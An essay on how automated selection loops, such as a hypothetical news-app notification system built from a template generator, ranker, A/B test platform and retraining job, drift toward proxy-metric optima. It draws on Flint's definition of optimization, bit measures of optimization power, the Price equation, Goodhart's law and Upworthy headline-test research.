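# Optimization by automated feedback loops whose parts are not agents

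## The parts of an automated selection loop

A selection loop generates variants of something, measures them, keeps the better ones and starts again from those. The variants can be headlines, page layouts, advertisements or the settings of a model that ranks videos. Internet companies have run such loops for at least two decades. People did most of the steps at first, and in some places software now does nearly all of them. In an automated loop, each part follows a simple rule for a task such as filling in a template, comparing two counts or refitting a model overnight. Although no part contains a description of where the service is heading, the service can keep moving toward one particular result for months, as if somebody had planned it.

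### The notification loop

In a hypothetical example, a news app sends its users a push notification every day, and no person writes, tests or approves the texts. Four automated components do that work. Each week, a template generator produces twelve variants of the current template, say "[Name] responds to [event]", with changes such as a different opening, fewer words, a question mark or a missing slot. A ranker, which is a statistical model, predicts how likely a given user is to open a given text. A test platform tries the ranker's top choice against the current template on real users, and adopts the new template if opens rise by a statistically significant amount and unsubscriptions rise by no more than 1%. A retraining job refits the ranker on the new logs every night.

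One week of the notification loop might go like this. One of the twelve copies leaves out the name ("A minister has responded to the leak") and gets the highest average score from the ranker. The platform then picks 400,000 users at random and, for seven days, sends half of them the old wording and half the new. In the old group 40,000 users open at least one notification, compared with 40,800 in the new group. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 600 tests, so the new wording passes the test on opens. It also passes on unsubscriptions, which rise by 0.6%, from 1,000 to 1,006. The platform makes the template without the name the current one for all users.

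That result affects the next round in two ways. The generator starts next week's alterations from the nameless template, so all twelve new copies descend from it. The logs also go to the retraining job. Because they contain many nameless texts that did slightly better than the named ones, the refitted ranker scores such texts slightly higher than before, which makes next week's top choice a little more likely to be nameless too. After a year, the app may well be sending texts that leave out almost everything a reader would want to know, though none of its code is written to withhold information. The loop's history is stored only in the template and the ranker's weights. If both were reset every Monday, the same four components could run forever without the changes accumulating.

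*PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that comes fairly close to this. A language model writes several notifications for the same video in different styles, small experiments on live traffic show which of two texts gets more clicks, and a ranker trained on those pairs picks the text to send. The paper reports that the click rate on the replaced notifications rose by 14%. The system differs from the notification loop in that the ranker, rather than the test platform, makes the final choice of text.

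### Tests, bandits and logs

An A/B test is a randomized experiment that shows different variants to different users and compares a metric. Because only chance decides who sees which variant, a difference in the metric too large to be due to chance must come from the variants. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experimenters from 15 online platforms, reports that a platform with over 10 million monthly users runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. With so many experiments, nobody can deliberate for long over each result, which is one reason to hand the decision to a rule.

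A plain A/B test is somewhat wasteful because a fixed share of users keeps getting the worse text until the end. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how Yahoo tested headlines this way on its front page, giving each an equal share of traffic for a set period and then sending all later traffic to the best performer. A bandit algorithm, the alternative named in the title, shifts traffic toward the better variants while the test is still running. The name comes from slot machines. Duolingo's *Hi its Duo the AI behind the meme* explains the company's bandit by comparing it to a gambler who tries many machines, tracks how often each pays out and gradually plays the good ones more. The machines stand for pre-written practice reminders, and a payout stands for a learner finishing a lesson.

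Early results can mislead, so a bandit has to keep trying variants that look bad so far. The headline-testing tool in Arc XP's *How Does Content Testing Select a Winner?* combines two scores for each variant, one for exploitation (its click rate so far) and one for exploration. In *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026) instead use Thompson sampling to choose marketing messages for a delivery app. This method keeps a probability distribution over how good each message might be, draws one value at random from each distribution and sends the message with the highest value. A message with little data has a wide distribution, so it is still sometimes chosen.

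Bandits also adopt changes while still measuring them, whereas a rule or a person decides what to adopt after an A/B test ends. With a bandit, there may be no point at which anyone could have rejected a change.

The ranker instead changes through retraining on logged behaviour. Operators retrain it often because habits and news change quickly. The Twitter system in *Should I send this notification?* (2022) uses only the most recent 24 hours of data to convert raw model scores into probabilities of an open. The logs record users' reactions only to the texts that were sent. The notification loop's selections from last week therefore make up much of the data the ranker learns from this week.

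The notification loop contains one cycle inside another. An inner loop trains or runs one model; here it is the nightly refit, which adjusts the ranker's weights to reduce its prediction error. An outer loop compares models or settings and decides which continue; here it is the weekly contest between templates. Only the outer loop creates pressure toward more opens, and the refit can reduce prediction error equally well while opens are falling. Outer loops can also work on much larger objects than a template. *AgentX* (2026) reports on another Kuaishou system, which proposes changes to recommendation algorithms, writes the code, tests it on live users and keeps or discards the result. In three weeks, the system turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch.

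### The metric and the guardrail

Opens are a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the operator wants. The news app's owner presumably wants people to still be reading it a year from now, and a one-week test can't measure that. *PROXIMA* (2026) calls a proxy reliable if its effects correlate with long-term effects across experiments, if it leads to the same decision as the long-term metric in most of them, and if both conditions hold in every segment of users. Opens could easily meet the first two conditions and fail the third, for instance if withheld names amuse casual readers but slowly drive away devoted ones.

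Proxies mislead less often than a sceptic might guess. Most participants in the workshop of Sigerson and colleagues thought it rare for an effect to change sign over time, and the paper cites a Netflix review of 200 tests in which the launch decision at two weeks agreed with the decision at two months 95% of the time. That comparison covers only two months, and some effects take longer to reverse. In one documented exception, Facebook cut its notifications down to the relevant ones, and time spent fell at first but had risen above the control group's after a year. A rule that relied on the early numbers would have rejected that change.

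A guardrail metric is a second metric that a variant must not worsen beyond a set limit if the platform is to adopt it. In the notification loop, this metric is the unsubscription count, and the limit is a 1% increase. With about 1,000 unsubscriptions in each group, chance moves the measured difference by 4 or 5% in either direction, so a text that truly raised unsubscriptions by 5% would still pass roughly one time in five.

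*TIM* (2024) describes a system that times notifications for a video app. Its guardrail required the share of users who switch notifications off to stay neutral. In a test, that share rose by 0.448% with a p-value of 0.47, which the developers counted as neutral. They may have been right, but failing to detect harm is weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's stronger rule, which is otherwise very like the notification loop's. A change ships only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly "non-inferior". For a guardrail with margin ε, where a positive effect δ means improvement, the test starts from the assumption that δ ≤ −ε, and the change passes only if the data reject it. The full rule also blocks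 a change if any metric gets significantly worse or if the experiment itself looks faulty. With a 1% margin, the notification loop would need around 25 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of clearing a harmless text. Adding guardrails lowers that chance. With ten independent guardrails, each at 80% power, the chance that a harmless change clears all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or under 11%, unless the experimenters enlarge the test. An operator in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to use the looser rule.

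### When a component counts as non-agentic

A non-agentic component applies a rule or a learned mapping without representing or planning for the outcome the whole system reaches. The test platform is the clearest case, since it holds a few counts and two thresholds. The generator has a list of edits, and the retraining job has a schedule and an error function to reduce. The ranker represents the chance that one user opens one text, but it does not represent the app's drift toward withheld information, which is the outcome the definition concerns.

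The label "agent" does not reliably identify agentic components. Jeunen and colleagues call their bandit learners agents, and these learners do pursue a reward based on events such as app opens and purchases. But a learner that only estimates which message earns more reward from which user is not agentic with respect to what happens to the readership as a whole. The Twitter system is closer to being agentic, because it sends a notification only if the expected discounted future reward of sending it exceeds that of holding it back. It computes later consequences, but only for one user at a time. *AgentX* is a selection loop with agentic components, because its language models read the results of past experiments and plan the next ones to improve the metric.

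The ranker itself came out of an optimization process, in which training repeatedly adjusted its weights to reduce an error. That alone does not make it an optimizer, just as a tide table that took months of fitting still only lists times. The ranker that Bie and colleagues built takes in two texts and returns the probability that one will get more clicks than the other, and it was right on about 74% of test pairs. That behavior shows no sign of planning. But anyone can read a whole tide table, and nobody can read some 300 million weights in the same way, so it can be hard to establish what a large model computes. The doubt seems slight for a small ranker that goes from text to number in a single pass. It is much greater for a language model that writes the variants, which is why the notification loop has a plain template generator.

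### What people still decide

Nobody approves the texts in the notification loop, but people chose its metric, wrote its adoption rule and can switch it off. The choice of metric alone can change which variant wins. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, the winning title is the one with the highest watch time, which the company prefers to click rate because a good title also keeps viewers from wasting time on the wrong video. YouTube then shows the winner to all viewers automatically, though the creator can stop the test or overrule the result. According to Google's *Monitor your experiments*, some types of advertising experiment automatically apply a favourable result and move 100% of traffic to the new campaign unless the advertiser turns the feature off.

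Most deployed loops leave people more to do than the notification loop does. For *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) interviewed six practitioners, who described seven stages from idea to launch decision, with managers' approval along the way. The whole process took from three months to over a year. The news site Upworthy ran 32,487 headline tests between 2013 and 2015. Each time, its editors decided whether to use the best performer or keep rewriting, according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021). Even *AgentX* includes human review before deployment.

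There is some evidence on how selection performs after people stop supplying new material. Jeunen and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the system, followed 8.8 million users for eleven months. Marketers supplied and refined the greetings, offers and tones of voice from which the software assembled messages for the first four months, then added nothing new for the last seven. Direct opens from notifications were 65% above the control group's in the first phase and 57% above in the second, with a decline toward the end. The software kept selecting without supervision, but only from material people had already supplied. The generator in the notification loop removes that limit, but only within the range of edits on its list.

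It is an open question whether such a loop optimizes as a whole when none of its parts represents the result it reaches, and, if it does, whether people who assess its risks should count it as having a goal. An assessor who checked each component of the notification loop for a dangerous aim would not find one.

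## Optimization without anything that represents the aim

In ordinary speech, optimization needs an optimizer, such as an engineer who improves an engine or a program that minimizes a function. The notification loop has no obvious optimizer. In 2020 Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, proposed a definition that doesn't require one. It concerns only how a whole system behaves, especially after somebody interferes with it.

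### Flint's definition and four cases

An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, toward a smaller set, the target configuration set, despite disturbances along the way. A configuration is a complete state of the system, which includes both the part that causes the changes and the part that is changed. No part of the system has to describe or prefer the target.

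Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x, computes the slope of (x² − 2)² at that point, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If somebody overwrites the guess with 1.9 halfway through, the program carries on from there and still ends at 1.41421. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer if somebody changed one of its values mid-run.

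A ball in a valley also counts as an optimizing system. It reaches its target, the bottom, from any starting point in the valley, even if somebody kicks it on the way down. But it optimizes only weakly, because a low fence would stop it. If a robot were there to get the ball to the bottom, the system could overcome the fence too. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, in that the more kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, the more strongly it optimizes.

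Flint's definition does not count a capped bottle of water as an optimizer, because the water stays where it already is and a drop that lands outside has no tendency to go back in. A definition based only on results might count it, since the cap keeps the water in a rather special place for water to be.

A tree is closer to the notification loop. It grows toward full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, and cutting off a branch changes its final shape but not its tendency to grow. Yet no part of the tree does the optimizing while the rest undergoes it. DNA is not a clear exception, since every cell holds a copy and DNA achieves nothing without the cell around it. Flint thinks there is often no answer to which part is the optimizer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A person could not earn money without a liver, but it would be odd to call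 the liver an optimizer of income. It would be odd in much the same way to call the retraining job the optimizer in the notification loop, even though the loop depends on it.

Suppose that, after a year, an engineer replaces the news app's best template with its original wording, "[Name] responds to [event]". On Monday the generator makes twelve altered copies, and one again leaves out the name. The ranker now has a year of logs and will probably give that copy the top score. If the copy truly earns 2% more opens, a test on 400,000 users detects the gain about nine times in ten. Noise in the unsubscription count then blocks about four harmless texts in ten. The nameless copy therefore has roughly an even chance of adoption each week, and the name will most likely be gone within a month. The other omissions can return in the same way.

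If the engineer also erases the ranker's weights, recovery takes longer. A ranker that picked among the twelve copies at random would put the nameless one forward only once every twelve weeks on average, so recovery would take about five months. In practice, the ranker would start learning again that same night. No part of the loop detects that a template is missing. The old result comes back because the edits, the users and the adoption rule that produced it are all still in place, though the new wording may differ from the old.

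So the loop fits the definition. Its target set is the templates that the generator's edits can no longer improve by enough for the test platform to detect. Texts that withhold almost everything belong to that set as long as users keep opening them. The basin has limits, however. If the engineer deletes the edit that drops a slot, the name stays in the template permanently.

She could also reverse the comparison in the test platform, so that it adopts texts with fewer opens. The loop would then drift just as steadily toward texts that hardly anyone opens. Flint calls this property retargetability, meaning that a tiny change can make the system optimize toward something else. A robot has it, a ball in a valley doesn't, and a tree falls in between, because changing its leaf shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells. The loop is more like the robot, because its metric is set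 in a single line of code.

### Objections to the definition

Some optimizers calculate their target directly instead of approaching it by stages. To minimize a bowl-shaped function, a program can work out algebraically where the slope is zero and print that point. An error halfway through stays in the result. This is certainly optimization in the ordinary sense of the word. Flint agreed, but replied that he was interested in processes that keep driving the world toward a target when something knocks them off course, whatever they are best called. He added that many methods that seem direct involve repeated approximation, such as when computing the square root in the quadratic formula.

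That seems a fair defence of the concept, but anyone who uses the concept to find risky systems could miss some. The news app could replace its weekly tests with one very good ranker that scored every possible template once and selected the highest-scoring one. Readers would get the same uninformative texts, but the program that chose them would not count as an optimizing system.

The word "larger" is also a problem. A basin of a million configurations is larger than a target set of 999,999, but a system that avoids one state in a million has hardly optimized anything. The count also depends on what a configuration includes. If a programmer added a thousand unused variables to a program and had it set them all to zero at every step, the basin would become enormous compared with the target, though the program would do nothing new of interest. Even the bottle cap can meet the size condition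 if one redraws the basin to include water outside the bottle. The test is then whether that water gets in, as it would through a one-way cap that let molecules enter but not leave. To say how much smaller a target is than its basin, one needs a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of configurations.

Some aims have no final state. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible has no target speed, and a company can always want more opens. This is a reason to rank states from worse to better instead of dividing them into targets and non-targets.

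Another objection is that almost any stable system counts as an optimizer. A metal bar with one hot end evens out in temperature from nearly any starting pattern, and does so again if someone heats it in the middle. Changing the target can also make a system qualify. A satellite does not return to its old orbit after a nudge, so it is not an optimizer with that orbit as its target. But thin air slows it down, and from almost any low orbit it ends up as wreckage on the ground, so it qualifies if that is the target. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, accepts that systems that settle into a stable state are optimizers, and treats agents as the more interesting class within them.

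One critic of Flint's proposal thought it too broad to help with work on risk, because pandemics, runaway global warming and AI systems would all count as "optimization risks" although they need quite different remedies. In the critic's view, agents differ from other optimizing systems because they learn, so they can steer toward an outcome in many environments without knowing beforehand which one they are in. The critic also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, since Flint had offered only trees. The notification loop is a reasonable candidate. It learns to a limited extent, since the same four components might well arrive at different templates in Japan than in Brazil, but it can change only templates, and only by the edits on its list.

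### Optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) had already proposed a way to measure optimization. It requires an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome without optimization. If p is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred, the optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits, so halving p adds one bit. Suppose the generator can reach 1,024 templates, all equally likely under random edits, and the loop ends with the one that ranks fourth by opens. Then p is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the optimization power is 8 bits.

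Flint's definition requires a system to recover from disturbances, but the score doesn't measure this. A template that became fourth best through a lucky typo would also score 8 bits, though nothing would bring it back if an engineer deleted it. A high score also isn't always evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a case in which any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

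Yudkowsky was mostly thinking of minds and their preferences. Alex Altair's 2023 draft keeps Yudkowsky's formula but doesn't require a mind, so any criterion can supply the ordering if it ranks every pair of states, with ties allowed, and is transitive. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that transitivity rules out circles, because a state that ranks below a second state must also rank below every state that ranks above the second.

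Altair's other change is to measure movement over time, because a single state's score can be pure luck. Half of all randomly chosen templates score 1 bit or more. If the system moves from state x to state y, and pₓ and pᵧ are the baseline probabilities of doing at least as well as x and y, the gain is log₂(pₓ/pᵧ) bits. If the news app began with a middle-ranked template, worth 1 bit, and reached the fourth best, worth 8 bits, the loop's gain is 7 bits. The gain is zero if the system stays in the same state and negative if it moves down the ranking.

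All these figures depend on the baseline. Altair imagines a fog-covered planet where probes land all over the surface and then roll together into a few places. This would surprise someone who cannot see the ground, but not someone with a map of the craters. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, uses a default distribution, meaning beliefs about what would happen without any action or after some default action. For the notification loop, a natural default is a copy of the loop that adopts or rejects each variant by coin toss. A company could run this copy on a small group of users and compare its results with those of the original.

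The ordering needs just as much care, because for any outcome someone can invent an ordering that ranks it highest and then call the system a powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky proposes treating the ordering as a hypothesis. An observer guesses it from some of the evidence, and the guess is useful only if it predicts the rest better than a simpler description would. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is a sufficient description, and the observer doesn't need to add that the coin aims at heads.

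In the notification loop, the platform's rule ranks texts by how often people open them, so that ranking is on record before any test runs. A ranking by how much the texts withhold is more suspect. Someone who noticed after a year that the texts had come to withhold more, and called this the loop's target, would have to predict something from it, for example that the omissions would return after an engineer restored the old template.

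### What a hundred tests can supply

A score in bits measures how rare a result is, not how many attempts it took. For a selection loop, we can calculate how the two are related. Suppose a loop draws k variants at random and keeps the one with the highest metric. Let u be the share of all possible variants that a given variant beats, so that u for a random variant is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of k falls below a given u only if all k do, which has probability uᵏ, so the winner's u has density k·uᵏ⁻¹.

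The standard yardstick for how far selection has shifted the distribution is relative entropy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the old, averaged over the new distribution. The old density is 1 everywhere, which leaves the average of ln k + (k − 1) ln u. For the best of k, ln u averages −1/k, and the shift comes to

ln k − (k − 1)/k nats,

where a nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits.

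For a test between two random variants, k is 2 and the formula gives only 0.193 nats, or 0.28 bits. But relative entropies of independent choices add up, so a hundred tests that each settle a separate feature of the texts give 19.3 nats, or about 28 bits. This total limits how small a set of outcomes the tests can reliably reach. If the tests are certain to reach a set, random choices would reach it with a probability of at least about 1 in 250 million.

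Most of the optimization here comes from repetition. A single contest among a hundred variants supplies only 5.2 bits, and to get 28 bits from one contest the app would have to compare about 660 million random variants at once. The hundred separate tests reach 28 bits with two hundred variants, because the app keeps each winner while the next test compares variants of something else.

The figure of 28 bits assumes that every test identifies the better variant. If each test were right only three times in four, regardless of how far apart the two variants were, the total would drop to about 6 bits. Real experiments lose less because they err mostly on variants that are close. Many tests also change nothing if the rule is to keep the old text unless the new one is significantly better.

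Independence is a strong assumption too. If the current template were compared with a new random one in each of a hundred rounds, the final winner would only be the best of 101 random variants, which amounts to 5.2 bits. The notification loop falls between these two cases. Its copies descend from the last winner, so improvements can accumulate, but shortening the text and leaving out the name may not help independently.

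The generator's list of edits also limits how many bits the tests can supply. A template with twelve yes-or-no features has 4,096 forms, and if random edits make them all equally likely, no number of tests can supply more than 12 bits. Users' tastes also have to stay the same, because if users tire of what they used to open, some of the gains from later tests only replace gains that were lost. The ranker can also supply bits, since it chooses among twelve copies before any test begins, and a perfect ranker would supply 2.3 bits this way. All these bits measure selection for opens, not changes in the texts' other qualities.

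### Selection and control

The arithmetic works because each test compares explicit candidates, which many optimizing systems never do. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that the word "optimization" covers two different things. In selection, a process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps a good one. In control, a process has only one path and must steer as it goes. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets partial feedback from its sensors and cannot repeat its flight. *Control vs Selection* (2024) illustrates selection with a device that teleports its user to any point in space and back until the user finds the target.

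Measuring optimization in bits requires alternatives to compare the outcome with. In selection, the candidates are known, so an observer can compare the winner with a random one. A missile takes only one path, so an observer first has to imagine the paths it could have taken.

The notification loop selects from week to week, because each test compares two texts that exist side by side. Over months it steers, because each text it adopts changes the conditions for later ones, as each turn of the missile does. The texts the app sends in March affect who still subscribes in June and what those subscribers expect. The app has only one readership, so nobody can go back to March and try the other wording on the same readers.

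The loop can correct itself in a limited way. If users grow tired of texts without a name, texts with one start to win tests, and the template changes back. But no component plans ahead. The platform compares two texts on this week's users, so a text that gets 2% more opens this week can win even if it leaves fewer people to open anything next year.

Demski points out that the most powerful controllers people know how to build contain a search. A chess program steers one real game by trying out many moves in a model of the board. The notification loop also steers by searching, but does most of its searching on real people. The ranker can discard eleven copies without showing them to anyone, but the platform has to send the twelfth to 200,000 users before it can reject it.

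One could dispute the label "selection" even for a single A/B test, because half the users get the worse text for a week. Demski counts bandit algorithms as control for a similar reason, since every choice brings a real gain or loss as well as information. He considers several ways to separate selection from control, finds exceptions to them, and comes to suspect that the two are kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. Both analyses are useful for a chess program and for the notification loop.

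*Selection vs Control* responded to a narrower definition, under which an optimizer must search internally for options that do well on an objective it explicitly represents. If we treat the whole loop as the optimizer, even this definition seems to fit where opens are the objective, because the loop searches through templates and the test platform's rule contains the metric. The definition does not fit the withholding of information, which no component represents, although the templates may come to withhold information just as reliably.

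Flint's definition covers both outcomes. If templates that leave out the facts keep coming back after an engineer deletes them, the loop optimizes toward such templates. This is de facto optimization, the reliable movement of a system toward a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not anything in it represents them. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does the same on a smaller scale, and hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Flint deliberately set aside whether optimization requires an intention, so showing that the loop optimizes by his definition leaves open whether it has a goal.

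## How selection on a metric changes what the metric leaves out

The test platform in the notification loop compares texts only by their opens, but it adopts the whole winning text. The next round of copies therefore starts from that text's length, tone and missing name as well, so the loop can change qualities that nobody measures. The rate of change depends on how these qualities vary with opens among the competing texts, and evolutionary biologists have had an exact formula for it since 1970.

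### The Price equation

The formula comes from George Price, who worked on the mathematics of natural selection. It holds for any population whose members leave different numbers of copies. The trait can be anything, as *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) points out, and researchers have applied the formula to subjects as different as the evolution of cooperation and the selection of music loops.

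Suppose text i makes up a share qᵢ of the texts in the current round, and zᵢ is the number of facts it gives. Its fitness wᵢ is the number of copies it leaves in the next round, and w̄ is the average fitness. The copies may differ from the original, so let Δzᵢ be the number of facts they gain or lose on average. The change in the average number of facts from one round to the next is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

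The Cov term is the effect of selection. The covariance of fitness and facts is the average of wz minus the average of w times the average of z, and it is negative if texts with more facts tend to leave fewer copies. The E term, where E is the average over the current texts, is the effect of copying. It multiplies each text's change by its fitness, so changes in texts that leave many copies count for more.

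The proof needs only arithmetic. In the next round, the descendants of text i make up a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the texts and contain zᵢ + Δzᵢ facts on average. To find the change in the average, we multiply these two quantities, sum over all the texts and subtract the old average. The parts with zᵢ add up to the selection term, and those with Δzᵢ add up to the copying term.

Suppose four texts contain four, three, two and one facts, an average of 2.5. The text with one fact gets the most opens, so the platform keeps only that text, and the generator makes four copies of it. Its fitness is 4 and the others' is 0, so the average fitness is 1. The average of wz, fitness times number of facts, is also 1, so the selection term is 1 − 2.5, or −1.5. If the generator's edits remove an average of 0.2 facts per copy, the copying term is −0.2. The new texts then contain 0.8 facts on average, 1.7 fewer than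 the old ones, although the platform measured only opens.

The two terms call for different remedies. If the generator's edits can drop a slot but not add one, the texts will lose facts even if the platform adopts variants at random. A better metric could offset that part of the loss, but the list of edits causes it.

The covariance doesn't show why the factual texts are selected less often. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that the selection term does not imply causation. The number of facts falls whether readers open a text because it leaves out the facts or just prefer short texts, which have less room for facts.

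### Ten rounds of the notification loop

A covariance is a regression slope times a variance, as *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) sets out. When two traits are measured in units of their own standard deviations, the slope is their correlation, ρ. A text one standard deviation above average in opens will differ from the average in the other trait by ρ standard deviations, on average, which puts it below average if ρ is negative. If selection raises opens by S standard deviations, it moves the other trait by ρ × S standard deviations. Animal breeders call this a correlated response.

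In a simplified notification loop without a ranker, the platform tests ten texts against each other each week and keeps the one with the most opens. Opens and reader benefit (how much a text is worth to the person who gets it) are both normally distributed, with a correlation of −0.2. The best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so each round raises opens by about that much and lowers benefit by about 0.31 standard deviations (0.2 × 1.54). If each new set of ten varies around the last winner as widely as the previous set did, ten rounds raise opens by 15.4 standard deviations and lower benefit by 3.1.

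A correlation of −0.2 is weak: in any round, the winner is worse for readers than the average text only about 62% of the time, so somebody who checked a few random winners would see little wrong. But the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the chance that readers are worse off than at the start rises to about 84% after ten rounds and nearly 99% after a year.

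So far the platform has measured each text's opens without error. Suppose instead that its measurements correlate only 0.5 with true opens, because each text goes to too few users. The winner's measured opens are still 1.54 standard deviations above average, but its true opens are only 0.77 above. If the measurement errors are unrelated to benefit, the correlation between measured opens and benefit is 0.5 × −0.2, or −0.1. Benefit therefore falls by 0.15 standard deviations per round, and ten rounds raise opens by 7.7 standard deviations and lower benefit by 1.5. The noise has halved both changes and left the ratio between them the same. An operator who responds by running bigger, more accurate tests will speed up the loss of benefit along with the gain in opens.

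If the platform could measure benefit as accurately as it measures opens, it could rank texts by opens plus 0.2 times benefit. When ρ is −0.2, this score is uncorrelated with benefit, so benefit would stay level on average, and opens would still rise by 1.51 standard deviations per round, 98% of the original gain. In this example, readers are worse off mainly because nobody measures benefit, since what they open conflicts only slightly with what is good for them.

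The shape of the distribution matters little for a single round. If opens were spread evenly between two limits, the best of ten would lie 1.42 standard deviations above average instead of 1.54. It is less safe to assume that every round brings fresh variation with the same spread. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* points out that the current covariance predicts only the immediate response, because the covariance itself changes as selection proceeds. If one standard deviation is worth 1% of opens, ten rounds would raise opens by about 15%, which might be possible for a young app. A hundred rounds would raise them by about 150%, but the generator would probably run out of useful edits long before that.

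A negative correlation between opens and benefit is plausible here because the platform compares different wordings for the same run of stories, so differences in the stories' importance don't affect the comparison. A wording that withholds the name can raise opens while lowering benefit. Across all the app's notifications, opens and benefit may well rise together, because important stories get more opens and also do readers more good, and this is presumably why the owner picked opens.

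### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that cause this, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes them.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the metric correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best one. The noisy tests above have the same effect, since the winning text's true opens are only half as far above average as its measured opens. When the correlation is positive but imperfect, the result falls short of the measurement but does no harm, and the operator can correct for this by discounting high readings in proportion to how unreliable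 they are.

Extremal Goodhart is more serious. In this form, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. Notifications may become clearer as they are shortened to about ten words, but a three-word notification is too short to inform the reader. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate, because the metric can stop tracking the goal abruptly and with little warning.

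The severity of such a breakdown depends partly on how often extreme values occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the metric further is merely useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Long tails, meaning that very large discrepancies are fairly common, favour the strong law, because the texts with the highest scores then tend to have them because of the discrepancy. The ten-round calculation does not account for this danger because it assumed normal distributions, which have thin tails.

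In causal Goodhart, the metric and the goal are correlated, but raising the metric does not raise the goal. People who open many news notifications may be well informed because an interest in the news leads to both, so getting someone to open more notifications won't necessarily inform them. The notification loop fails mostly in this way. The owner chose opens as the metric because they correlate with benefit across stories and readers, but the generator then produced notifications that raised opens without adding any benefit.

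*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines adversarial Goodhart as involving adversaries who try to game the metric. For example, a publisher who earns money per open might write teasers that promise more than the article delivers. Under this definition, the adversarial form needs an agent with its own aims who knows or guesses what the metric rewards. The regressional, extremal and causal forms need only variants and a rule that picks among them, so the notification loop could show all three. The adversarial form may also be possible without anyone trying to game the metric, if the publisher runs its own automatic loop that happens to be tuned to the app's metric.

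### Headlines at Upworthy

Testing whether selection on a real metric also changes other traits requires many experiments on similar texts, with the texts preserved. Upworthy's headline tests are a rare public collection of this kind. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines per story, and the most promising went into a test. For *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021), Matias, Munger and colleagues interviewed current and former staff, who said editors watched the results come in, stopped a test when they had seen enough and sometimes published a headline other than the best performer. *When curiosity gaps backfire* gives an early example of what worked. The original caption of one video gave the speaker's name, Zach Wahls, and his subject. The founders replaced it with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", which left out the name, as happened in the notification loop.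 The video drew 17 million views.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used these tests to measure the effect of single words. They registered their hypotheses before they had access to the main data from 22,743 experiments. Removing tests with only one distinct headline left 12,448 experiments, with 53,699 headlines and 205 million views. The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, so that grim stories could not distort the result. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1.0%.

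An effect of 2.3% is tiny in any one test. According to Ottaviani and colleagues, the median test compared four headlines and drew 201 clicks in total, so each headline got about 50 clicks, and one negative word added about one click. No editor could have seen that on the dashboard. But the effect is clear across thousands of tests, and a rule that always kept the most-clicked headline would have slightly favoured negative words each time without anyone noticing.

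Sad words in headlines raised clicks and joyful words lowered them, as the researchers had predicted. Fearful words lowered clicks, contrary to their prediction, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. So a loop trained on Upworthy readers' clicks would have made headlines sadder but not more frightening, although the old rule that bad news sells would lead one to expect both.

The study measures a covariance, which is only the first step toward a drift in what gets published. At Upworthy, people wrote each headline, and the company presented itself as a source of positive news. Positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones in the tested headlines (2.83% of all words against 2.62%). Click rates also fell over the life of the site, perhaps because the style had lost its novelty. Selection pressures like these can weaken as readers get used to what they produce.

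The archive's creators, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), reported in *Author Correction* that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, were probably not properly randomized. They suspect that a web cache had served one headline at a time to everyone. The affected tests ran from June 2013 to January 2014, within the period that Robertson and colleagues had studied, and the correction came out a year after their paper. A fault of this kind is unlikely to have produced a preference for negative words by itself, but the exact figure of 2.3% deserves some caution. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) have since analysed 43,932 headlines and found that negative language and words about group identity each add to a headline's appeal.

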